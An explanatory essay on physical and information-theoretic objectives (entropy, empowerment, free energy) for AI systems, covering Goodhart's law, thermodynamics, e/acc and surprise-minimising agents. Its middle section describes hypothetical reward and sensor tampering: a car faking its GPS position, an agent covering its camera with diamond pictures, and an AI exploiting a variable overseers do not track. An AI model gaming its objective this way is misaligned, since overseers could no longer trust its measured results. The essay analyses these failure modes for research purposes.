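# Entropy, Empowerment and Free Energy as Objectives for AI Systems

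## Why a physical objective is attractive, and the measures involved

Entropy, empowerment and free energy are quantities from physics and information theory that some researchers have proposed as goals for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system usually has an objective, a quantity that its designers build or train it to maximize or minimize, such as the score in a game or a person's rating of an answer. Such objectives work well enough for narrow tasks, but they are hard to write for a system that will act in many situations over a long time, because what people would want from it has no agreed definition and no formula. A quantity from physics seems to avoid this difficulty. The entropy of a gas, for example, has a formula that doesn't depend on any ethical judgment.

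Some proposals would have an AI system lower entropy, which is roughly the amount of disorder or uncertainty in something. Others are based on the options open to a system. Causal path entropy measures how varied its possible futures are, and empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Free energy, in the sense neuroscientists use, is an upper limit on how surprising observations are under a model of the world. Proponents of these objectives hope that a designer could state a goal exactly without first stating what people value.

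### Tegmark's argument

The physicist Max Tegmark has described both the appeal of a physical objective and the problem with it. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) begins with an AI that keeps improving. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to build a better model of the world, and it may then discover that its goal referred to nothing. Tegmark's example is an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Once it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds no souls, its instructions no longer specify any action. Tegmark thinks that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in the same way, and he repeated this part of the argument in a book excerpt, *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017).

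Tegmark argues that ordinary evaluative words such as "delicious", "good" and "happy" are fragile because they trace back to an optimisation problem that evolution was solving, which is also the only reason human preferences exist. These words are not guaranteed to have a rigorous meaning outside the circumstances in which they arose. A function that scored every possible future for goodness would have to cover more than a googolplex of particle arrangements (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Most of those arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience to judge them by.

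Functions of physical quantities are different, on his account. They are the only goals programmable today that are sure to stay well defined as the AI grows more intelligent. He mentions entropy and dismisses it at once, since a closed system maximises its entropy without anyone's help and, gravity aside, ends in a uniform and unchanging state. He then lists other candidates:

- the fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, "say humans or E-Coli";
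- causal entropy, which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed and which Tegmark describes as a proxy for future opportunities;
- the AI's ability to predict the future, in the spirit of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent;
- the computational capacity of the universe;
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which Giulio Tononi has equated with a quantity called integrated information.

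Tegmark finds no reason to believe that any of these is desirable. Consciousness looks the most promising, since a universe without it would have no meaning on most definitions of the word, but he asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are better than 9 billion happy ones. More generally, he argues that human beings appear to be "a historical accident" and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. Evolution shaped people to reproduce in a particular habitat, using rough heuristics. An AI designed to maximize computation would presumably have better uses for the atoms in a human body. He concludes that a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal could achieve it more fully by eliminating us.

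That last claim is more an assertion than a proof, and it assumes an AI strong enough to get near the true optimum of its objective. The first item on his own list is also an awkward case for it, because a universe with as much human matter as possible does contain humans. But this exception does little to support the idea of a physical objective, since somebody would have to define "human" in terms of particles, and the optimum would be the greatest mass of bodies, whatever their lives were like.

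A more serious objection is that physical goals may not stay defined. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes how a goal can lose its meaning when an agent replaces its ontology, the set of things that exist in its model. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps not objects at all, it is no longer obvious how to score a state. This loss is not inevitable, since physicists did carry temperature over into quantum theory, but they had to work out how to translate it.

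de Blanc tried to automate that step for a toy case. An agent believes that it stands in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end; it then learns that there are five. A search program looked for the mapping between the two models that made their predictions agree best, and the best of ten runs matched the right-hand end of one corridor to the right-hand end of the other. He called the method ad hoc and said that it would not be computationally feasible for large models. Later writers on AI safety chose diamond as a test case because it seems so easy to define. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts carbon atoms with bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and accepts any crisp definition on condition that it has no unforeseen maximum at things that people would not regard as diamonds. Even so, the entry *ontology identification* describes the task of writing a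 program that pursues this goal, with unlimited computing power, as a very difficult open problem. Tegmark's premise therefore holds only in a weaker form: physical goals are less likely than everyday ones to come apart, and the guarantee he gives them is too strong.

Tegmark sorts goals by whether they are definable and whether they are desirable. A third question for any candidate objective is whether a system can compute or estimate its value, because the system can't act on it otherwise.

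- Is the quantity well defined? "Meaningfulness" is not, at least so far.
- Can the system measure it? The computational capacity of the universe may have a definition, but no instrument reads it.
- Is more of it better (or less of it, where the system is to make it small)? The temperature of a room has a definition and a cheap instrument, and beyond a narrow range more of it is worse.

### The basic measures of information

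Most of the proposed objectives consist of a few quantities from information theory, and a coin is enough to illustrate them.

Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, where he asked for a measure of uncertainty that varies smoothly with the probabilities, that grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and that gives the same total when one splits a choice into two successive choices. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula does all this:

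H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. A fair coin has H = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, which is lower because its outcome is easier to predict. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n bits when all are equally likely.

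The surprisal of a single observation x is −log₂ q(x), where q(x) is the probability a model assigned to x beforehand. If a model assigns heads a probability of 0.9, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32. If the coin does land heads 90% of the time, the model's average surprisal equals the coin's entropy, 0.47 bits. A model that assigns heads a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit on every toss of the same coin. Surprisal therefore depends on both the model and the event, so a system can lower it by improving the model or by changing what happens.

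The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

With P as the true 90/10 coin and Q as the fair-coin model, D = 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits. This is the extra surprisal from using the wrong model, 1 − 0.47. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A fair coin described by a 90/10 model gives 0.74 bits. The divergence is infinite when the model gives zero probability to something that occurs.

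Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and gets 1 in 100 wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per symbol, which leaves 0.919 bits per symbol, or 919 bits a second. Simply subtracting the 10 errors a second would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line carried pure noise, half the symbols would be right by chance, so the same subtraction would give 500 bits a second even though the receiver learned nothing. Mutual information is correctly zero in that case. It is also symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty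 about X.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution can achieve. The capacity of Shannon's line is 0.919 bits per symbol, reached when the sender uses the two symbols equally often. A sender who transmits zeros 90% of the time gets only 0.41 bits per symbol through the same line, but the capacity is unchanged because it doesn't depend on how the line is used. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations, so it doesn't depend on which actions the agent actually takes.

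### Whose entropy, of what?

Each of these formulas requires a variable X and a list of its possible values, which someone has to choose. Adami (2016), in *What is Information?*, illustrates this with a coin whose entropy is 1 bit if only heads and tails count. If players also record which of four quadrants the face points to, the same coin has eight equally likely outcomes and 3 bits of entropy. They could add the coin's temperature after landing, the states of its molecules, and so on without an obvious end. Adami concludes that a physical object's entropy is undefined until someone specifies which degrees of freedom matter. He quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who considered even thermodynamic entropy "an anthropomorphic concept", a property of the experiments that people choose to perform on a system.

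The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the units used to measure it. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre track, the entropy of its position is log₂ 1 = 0 bits when measured in metres and log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits in centimetres. If the robot then learns which half of the track it is on, the entropy falls to −1 bit in metres and 5.64 bits in centimetres, a drop of 1 bit in both cases. Shannon noted that the entropy of a continuous variable depends on the coordinate system, but the difference between two entropies does not. Mutual information and channel capacity are such differences, which is one good reason to prefer them as objectives.

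These measures still depend on a choice of variables. For example, the mutual information between a robot's motor commands and its camera image can increase without increasing the mutual information between those commands and the position of a person in the room. Recent physical theories of intelligence have the same dependence. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as goal-directed work per nat of irreversibly processed information. It describes this measure as relative to scale and boundary, so its value depends on the level of detail and on where one draws the edge of the system.

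"Minimise entropy" becomes a goal only when a designer specifies whose entropy to minimise, and over which variables. This makes a physical objective less appealing, because the choice still depends on the designer's judgement about what matters. A proposal that leaves the variables open is not fully defined, however exact its formula.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and sensor tampering

Few people want high mutual information for its own sake. They want something that seems to go along with it, such as a person's freedom to act, and use mutual information as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a decision-maker who does not know the value that the true goal assigns to each state of the world, and so selects states by a metric. When a system pursues the metric, the result depends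 on how the metric and the goal are related among the states the system selects. Those states may be quite unlike the ones in which the relationship was first noticed.

Goodhart's law is the observation that such relationships tend to fail under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 about statistical regularities that authorities use for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) follows the idea from him through Keith Hoskin's reformulation to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. The common wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

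- Regressional: to select for an imperfect proxy is also to select for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the case of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link. A teacher who alters the grades raises the average and teaches nobody anything.
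- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the metric. In the (possibly invented) story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and that both the goal and the error follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal spread. A state with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected goal value of 2. This score overstates the expected goal value, but a higher score is still better on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this mild result depends on the normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough that the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, higher proxy values go with lower goal values. This can happen even when the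 proxy is an exact physical quantity, because the "error" is the gap between the quantity and what people wanted from it, and measuring the quantity more precisely does not close that gap. Extremal failure seems the greatest worry for physical objectives, since human life occupies a narrow range of physical conditions and an optimiser has no reason to stay within it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies AI systems trained against a learned score. According to the paper, its experiments probably do not capture the adversarial mechanism at all, because the models were too weak to manipulate the score actively, and its results might not hold for models that can.

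Sensor tampering means raising a score by changing what the sensors report instead of changing the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as pushing the relationship between the facts that matter for a task and the observations used to compute reward outside the range that the designers intended. A robot that turns its head also changes this relationship, but harmlessly. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. In another, an agent on a grid earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Certain squares let it stick a picture of a diamond over part of its camera, and it gets the highest reward by covering the whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal. An agent that merely finds a state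 to which the designers gave too high a score is also gaming its objective, but it is not tampering, because its sensors are still accurate.

An agent that plans from the same observations that determine its reward may need them to be accurate, and Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens its incentive to corrupt them. This protection disappears when the reward comes from a separate sensor.

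Information measures are particularly exposed, because in practice a system computes most of them from its own observations. De Blanc points out that a goal stated in terms of an agent's inputs has the advantage of surviving any change in its model of the world, since the possible inputs stay the same. He still rejects the approach, because designers care about the world and the input is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead. Everitt and colleagues find that this works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly, which is de Blanc's translation problem applied to the agent's own beliefs. In their example, one version of an agent's model might use the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) to mean 90% confidence in a fact, and the next version might use the same pair to mean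 10%. The reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour although nothing in the world had changed.

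## Thermodynamic entropy and energy use as goals

Physicists have measured thermodynamic entropy since the nineteenth century, in joules per kelvin, and it is probably the best understood of the quantities people have proposed as goals. A designer might tell an AI to lower it, because living things and cities look more ordered than their surroundings, or to raise it, because physical processes raise it anyway. Some writers have also based an ethics on energy, and they disagree about whether to save it or use it faster.

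### The entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs

Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy counts arrangements. A microstate gives the exact position and velocity of every particle in a system, while a macrostate describes the same system by a few large-scale quantities such as pressure and temperature. If W microstates are compatible with a macrostate, its entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Take four molecules in a box and record only how many are in the left half. One arrangement puts all four on the left, so S = k ln 1 = 0. Six arrangements put two on each side, so S = k ln 6 = 1.79k. With 10²³ molecules the nearly even arrangements outnumber the rest so heavily that nobody ever sees a gas gather in one half of its container.

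J. Willard Gibbs started from a probability p for each microstate:

S = −k Σ p ln p

If all W microstates are equally likely, this reduces to Boltzmann's formula. The general expression is also Shannon's formula, apart from the constant and the base of the logarithm, and one bit corresponds to k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. According to *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024), Boltzmann and Gibbs both wrote down this expression, but neither called it entropy. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that the two entropies share more than a formula. He treated statistical mechanics as a form of inference, in which the usual rules of calculation follow from choosing the probability distribution with the greatest entropy that fits the measurements.

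Physicists still disagree about which entropy to use for systems that are not in equilibrium. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) finds that the Gibbs and Boltzmann entropies nearly coincide for a large system in thermal equilibrium but can differ otherwise, and favors Boltzmann's because it is a property of an individual system. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, defended Gibbs's and derived S = k ln W from it. The choice would matter for an AI's objective because the Gibbs entropy of an isolated system, computed from its exact probability distribution, stays constant whatever happens inside. An AI that was part of the system and scored on this entropy could not change its score.

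### Jaynes and the choice of variables

Entropy changes only if the description of a system leaves out some microscopic detail. Choosing which detail to ignore is called coarse-graining. Jaynes used the word more narrowly, for an averaging step that he rejected as a proof of the second law of thermodynamics, but he insisted that entropy depends on such a choice. His 1965 example was a crystal of Rochelle salt, which, like Adami's coin, has no single entropy of its own. Its entropy is a function of temperature and pressure in one set of experiments, and of temperature, strain and electric polarisation in another.

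Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, took this further with an imaginary discovery. Suppose that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that one dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has found yet. A chemist today who mixed half a mole of each would say that the entropy had not changed, and every measurement available today would be consistent with that. A later chemist with some Whifnium would say that the same mixing raised the entropy by R ln 2, or 5.8 joules per kelvin (R is the gas constant), although every atom followed the same path. Both would be right, but only the later chemist has the means to get work out of the mixing, about 1,700 joules at room temperature. This takes a piston of Whifnium, which lets one kind of argon through, and a second piston that lets only the other kind through.

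Entropy is still objective in the sense that, once someone has chosen the variables, it can be measured and correctly predicts how much work is available. Jaynes compared it to the number of fish a person catches, which is an objective fact even though it depends on how much that person knows about fish. But physics does not determine which variables to choose. Tegmark counts entropy among the goals sure to stay well defined, and he specifies coarse-grained entropy, which already depends on someone's choice of variables.

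The choice also could let an AI game the objective. In Jaynes's story, an observer who knows nothing of Whifnium watches the pistons turn heat from the surroundings entirely into work, and concludes that total entropy has fallen by 5.8 joules per kelvin, in violation of the second law. Jaynes thought a better informed trickster could always arrange something like this, because a physical system always has more variables than anyone is observing. An AI that discovered a variable unknown to its overseers could lower the entropy they calculate in the same way, without tampering with their instruments, which would all still be accurate.

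### What counts as lowering entropy

Suppose the designers settle on the chemist's ordinary variables and ask an AI to minimize entropy. When one gram of water freezes at 273 kelvin, it releases 334 joules of heat and its entropy falls by 334/273 = 1.2 joules per kelvin, or 1.3 × 10²³ bits in Shannon's units. If people have written 200 million books of a million characters each, at eight bits per character, the text of all those books comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The AI would therefore earn about 80 million times as much reward for freezing the gram of water as for removing all uncertainty about the text of those books.

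If the objective is to minimize thermodynamic entropy, the best possible score goes to a perfect crystal at absolute zero, which has a single microstate and so an entropy of zero. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. Liquid water at room temperature has an entropy of about 3.9 joules per kelvin per gram, and a city and its inhabitants contain a lot of water, so the objective favors freezing them.

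The score also depends on where the designers draw the boundary, because a freezer only moves entropy somewhere else. In a kitchen at 293 kelvin, even an ideal freezer needs about 24 joules of work to freeze the gram of water, and it releases 358 joules into the room. The room's entropy then rises by 1.2 joules per kelvin, exactly as much as the water's falls. A freezer that used three times as much work would raise the total entropy of the kitchen, including the water, by 0.17 joules per kelvin. An AI that ran this freezer would therefore score well if the designers measured only the ice tray and badly if they measured the whole kitchen. Adding up the entropies of all the parts would not reliably avoid the problem. Jaynes notes that when systems interact, only the entropy of the whole is meaningful, since correlations make it smaller than the sum.

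If the boundary includes everything, total entropy can't reliably fall, so the AI can only slow its increase. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, which adds about 0.3 joules per kelvin to the entropy of the surroundings every second. In four seconds, this offsets the entropy decrease from freezing a gram of water. An AI trying to minimize total entropy would therefore have a reason to stop metabolism as well as fires and engines.

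A defender could reply that the AI was meant to care about the order of libraries, cities or bodies, not the order of molecules. That seems right, but the objective is then a list of things to keep in particular arrangements, and entropy would only supply a unit for measuring departures from those arrangements.

### What counts as raising entropy

Maximizing entropy is a flawed goal because, as Tegmark pointed out, entropy rises without an AI's help. If the whole universe reaches maximum entropy, the result is heat death, a state with no differences left, in temperature or anything else, that could be used to do work. An AI could change only how soon this happens.

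The simplest way for an AI system to increase entropy faster could be to burn things. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 34 million joules, which adds roughly 116,000 joules per kelvin to the entropy of surroundings at 293 kelvin. If an ambulance burns the litre on the way to a hospital, the work done by the engine also ends up as heat in the brakes, tyres and air. The total entropy increase is therefore nearly the same as if someone had set fire to a puddle of petrol, regardless of whether the trip helps a patient.

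The forum post *A Somewhat Vague Proposal for Grounding Ethics in Physics* tries to base ethics on the rate of entropy increase instead. The author supposes that experience comes from change, that all experience is good, and that some intermediate rate might produce the most experience. A commenter asked whether this means torture is better than boredom, and the author agreed that the idea needed refining. Any refinement would have to distinguish good experience from bad, which the rate of entropy increase does not do.

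### The effective-accelerationist argument

The best-known argument of this family comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, AI included, to develop as fast as possible. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set it out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*; the first name is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They draw on the work of another physicist, Jeremy England, on what he calls dissipative adaptation. "Free energy" here has the physicist's meaning of energy available for work. Their notes are in point form, and the main line of argument runs roughly as follows:

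1. Life arose because matter under an external supply of energy rearranges itself to capture that energy and to preserve and copy its own form.
2. The universe therefore exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this process. Intelligence is a faster version, and so is capitalism, which directs resources to whatever organisations make use of them.
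4. Central control suppresses variation, and a system with less variation adapts less well.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

In the second step, the favoured futures convert free energy into entropy, but in the fifth, Jezos and bayeslord write of converting it into "utility", which has no term in England's physics. Without that substitution, the argument would give as much reason to favour the burning puddle as the ambulance.

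*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but disputes the second step. England compares how likely a system is to end up in each of two states, and the result depends on four terms. These favour the state closer to thermal equilibrium, the state from which the system could more easily return to where it started, the state reached with more dissipation on average, and the state whose dissipation varies less from path to path. More dissipation therefore makes a state more likely only if the other terms are equal. The derivation also assumes that the system is in contact with a heat bath while an outside force does work on it. This is true of a shaken Petri dish in a water bath and of the Earth in sunlight, but not, as far as anyone knows, of the universe as a whole, because nothing outside supplies it with energy.

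The post also considers cases where the theory does apply. A tree in a sealed plot turns sunlight into heat, but bare soil would turn the same sunlight into the same amount of heat. This is slightly too simple, since a dark forest absorbs light that pale sand would reflect, but black paint would have the same effect. Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does, and has no life. Most of the entropy in the observable universe belongs to its cosmic event horizon, followed by black holes. The stars have some 44 orders of magnitude less entropy than the horizon. A colony of bacteria would need 223 generations of doubling to match the stars, and by then it would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter there is. Dropping a given mass into a black hole would produce more entropy than turning it into living things. So even if the universe did have a preferred direction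 of this kind, it would not obviously lead to a larger civilisation.

The other objection is that the existence of a tendency in nature is not a reason to promote it. The same post observes that nature also had a tendency towards infant death, which people chose to resist. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

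One reply from defenders, as a critic reports it in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, is that fighting the universe is pointless because the universe will win. If the outcome were certain, there would be no reason to resist it, but there would be no reason to advocate it either, and Jezos and bayeslord clearly think that regulation can slow the process. A more careful version says that groups which resist will lose out to groups which don't. That may be true in some cases, but a prediction about who survives doesn't show that their survival is good.

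A second reply, from Jezos and bayeslord, is that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because unconscious systems would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* includes a defence of Jezos on this ground against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness. The defence is fair, and it shows that he values something besides dissipation. But the reply depends on selection preserving consciousness, which the notes assert without evidence. A commenter on *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* guesses that a committed believer would go further and call humanity the misaligned party, for having rebelled against entropy by developing love and friendship. E/acc writers need not accept that, but it is hard to see how they could rule it out from the thermodynamic premises alone.

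Part of the movement's case does not depend on these premises. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* comes from a self-described radical libertarian who is content with the movement's libertarian slant. The claim that markets are better than planners at finding uses for new technology is economic, and one can defend or attack it without mentioning entropy.

### Ostwald's imperative and Floridi's "entropy"

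A century earlier, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same physics. He reasoned that people should take care of free energy because it runs down irreversibly. *Technische Energetik* quotes his "energetic imperative" in German, which translates roughly as "Waste no energy, put it to use!" According to the encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he meant it to replace Kant's categorical imperative. If the second law can be used to argue for both thrift and acceleration, it probably doesn't determine which to choose.

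Max Weber (1909), in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*, reviewed Ostwald's system when it was new. Ostwald measured progress by the ratio of usable energy obtained for a practical end to raw energy put in. An oil lamp scored 2% and a gas lamp with a mantle 10%. He thought the rule of law was the same kind of improvement, because it saves the energy people waste in fighting. Weber objected that technical progress often lowers the ratio. The most efficient conversion would be infinitely slow, so people accept waste in exchange for speed. Human muscle uses its fuel more efficiently than any generator, so it is hard to explain by efficiency why mechanical looms replaced hand looms. Weber argued that costs and prices do not simply follow the quantity of energy consumed.

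His deeper complaint was that Ostwald deduced standards of value from the facts of his own science. The German word for the ratio, *Güteverhältnis*, made this easier. The *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984) explains that the word is in effect a technical term for efficiency, but that *Güte* also means goodness. The ratio already depends on a practical end, since nobody can say how much of a lamp's energy is useful without knowing that people wanted light. Ostwald's own conclusions varied accordingly. Before 1914 he opposed war as a waste of energy, but during the war he defended German nationalism, arguing that the German state wasted the least.

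The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in his information ethics, developed at length in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), that entropy ought not to be caused, that it ought to be prevented and removed, and that the flourishing of informational entities ought to be promoted. By entropy he means the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of things considered as bodies of information, which for him include people and animals as well as databases. He warns that this is different from the physicist's entropy, so his principles are not a call to lower thermodynamic entropy.

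Burning a book shows how the two meanings of entropy differ. A half-kilogram book releases roughly 8 million joules, which adds about 27,000 joules per kelvin to a room, and burning the same weight of blank paper would add the same amount. A million characters of text correspond to less than 10⁻¹⁶ joules per kelvin, too little for any instrument to detect in the total. For Floridi, the loss of the text matters most. His principle is closer to something people might want, and for that reason it lacks the supposed advantage of a physical objective. It has no unit, and someone has to judge which informational entities matter and how badly each has been damaged.

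### Landauer's limit

Information and heat do meet in one exact result. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure takes a memory that could be in either of two states and leaves it in one particular state, so the surroundings must take up the entropy the memory loses. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) emphasises that the erasure requires this energy, and that storing a bit in an ideal memory requires none.

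Experimenters needed about fifty years to test this. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a laser to hold a microscopic bead in one of two wells, which served as a one-bit memory. They lowered the barrier between the wells so the bead could cross, and calculated the work and heat from its path. The kT ln 2 figure assumes that the two states are the same size. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with unequal wells in which erasure took less work than kT ln 2. The work also depends on the time allowed for erasure, a relationship that *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) examines.

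The limit does not depend on whether the bits are worth keeping. At 300 kelvin, erasing the text of the 200 million books in the earlier example would release at least 5 millionths of a joule of heat, and the minimum is the same for an equal quantity of random digits. An AI with the objective of minimizing this heat would do best by not computing at all.

### Learning by maximum work extraction

If ignorance has a cost in energy, knowledge should be worth something. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, made this precise. Their agent is a physical device that receives a sequence of L symbols from its environment, for instance magnetic spins that point up or down. It acts on each symbol in turn and stores any work it gains, as if by lifting a weight. The way its energy levels change over time encodes a model of the environment.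 For an efficient agent, the average work from a sequence y is

W = kT [ln q(y) + L ln n]

where q(y) is the probability that the model gave to the sequence and n is the number of possible symbols. The second term does not depend on the model. The agent that extracts the most work from given data is therefore the one whose model gave the data the highest probability, and machine learning already has a standard method, maximum likelihood, that selects exactly that model.

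The biased coin from the previous section gives an example, with 90% of the spins pointing up. A model with the correct probability has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits per spin, so the agent gains an average of (1 − 0.47) kT ln 2 = 0.53 kT ln 2 of work per spin. An agent that assumes a fair coin gains nothing. An agent that expects 90% of the spins to point down has an average surprisal of 3.0 bits and loses an average of 2.0 kT ln 2 per spin.

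Boyd and colleagues prove this equivalence only for agents that waste no work when their model is right, whose memory holds everything about the past that helps to predict the future, and whose gains all come from information, with no change in the energy of the symbols themselves. Their worked example is an agent without memory, which learns how often spins point up but cannot learn any pattern in their order. They leave open whether the winning agent goes on extracting work from new data. Their formula suggests that it might not, because of the problem statisticians call overfitting. An agent whose model gave the training sequence a probability of 1 would extract the maximum work from it, but would then lose an unlimited amount of work on the first sequence the model had ruled out.

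The result is impressive as a theory of what it takes to harvest energy from a pattern, but it does not supply a goal worth giving to an AI. The agent does not influence the symbols. One that could would gain most from an endless run of identical spins, which yields the full kT ln 2 each time and needs almost no model. The amounts of energy are also minute. At 300 kelvin the biased spins yield 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules each, so lifting a kilogram by one metre would take about 6 × 10²¹ of them, while a burning match releases around a thousand joules. An AI told simply to maximise useful work would get far more of it from coal or sunlight than from prediction, and its objective would still not specify what the work was for.

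## Predictability as a goal: low entropy in observations and model outputs

Surprisal depends on both events and the model, so an agent can lower it by moving to situations that its model already predicts well. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) used this as a training signal for game-playing agents and simulated robots. In 2025, several groups applied a related idea by training language models to lower the entropy of their own answers. Neither method needs anyone to mark behaviour as right or wrong. Both have produced useful results, but only under conditions that the formulas don't specify.

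### Surprise-minimising agents

SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect more reward. Normally a designer decides what earns reward, such as points in a game. In SMiRL, the reward for reaching a state s is

r(s) = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the agent's own model gave to s just beforehand. This is surprisal with the sign reversed, so familiar states earn more than strange ones. Since average surprisal is never below the entropy of the states visited, an agent that earns a high reward over a whole episode (one run of the game) has stayed within a narrow range of states.

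In the simplest version, the model is reset at the start of each episode and the agent refits it after every step. For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues used a board of 4 by 10 cells and pieces of three squares. The model was one number per cell, the fraction of earlier states in which that cell contained a block. If a cell near the top has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty gives 0.15 bits of surprise and finding it full gives 3.32 bits, the same as heads and tails for the 90/10 coin. The board's total surprise is the sum over all 40 cells. A board that fills up after being nearly empty for a long time therefore scores badly, and an agent can avoid this by clearing rows.

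Each action affects the reward in two ways, by changing the next state and by changing the probabilities the model assigns to later states. The policy therefore receives the model's parameters as an input, which lets it learn to accept some surprise now for less surprise later. One test used a maze with a safe room and enemies that chased the agent, and the doors appeared in different places in each episode. Looking for the doors raised surprise at first, but the safe room was much more predictable than the rest of the maze. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room, but the agent found it when given an added bonus for visiting new places.

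After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent explicitly penalized for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly at these tasks. In Tetris they made ever more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and the robot jumped off the cliff.

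### Why the world has to be unstable

In all of these tests, an agent has to act skilfully to keep its surroundings predictable because, for example, blocks keep falling or enemies keep firing. Berseth and colleagues checked this by estimating the entropy of the states that different policies visit. In Tetris the estimate was 17.1 for random actions, 18.6 for a novelty-seeking agent and 5.2 for SMiRL. In the Atari game Berzerk it was 180.0 for random actions, 197.2 for the novelty seeker and 177.1 for SMiRL. Surprise minimisation could hardly improve on random actions in Berzerk, so it gave the agent little incentive to learn. In an environment that changes little on its own, the most predictable policy may be to stand still. Critics of free-energy theories of the brain similarly object that a creature averse to surprise should stay in a dark room.

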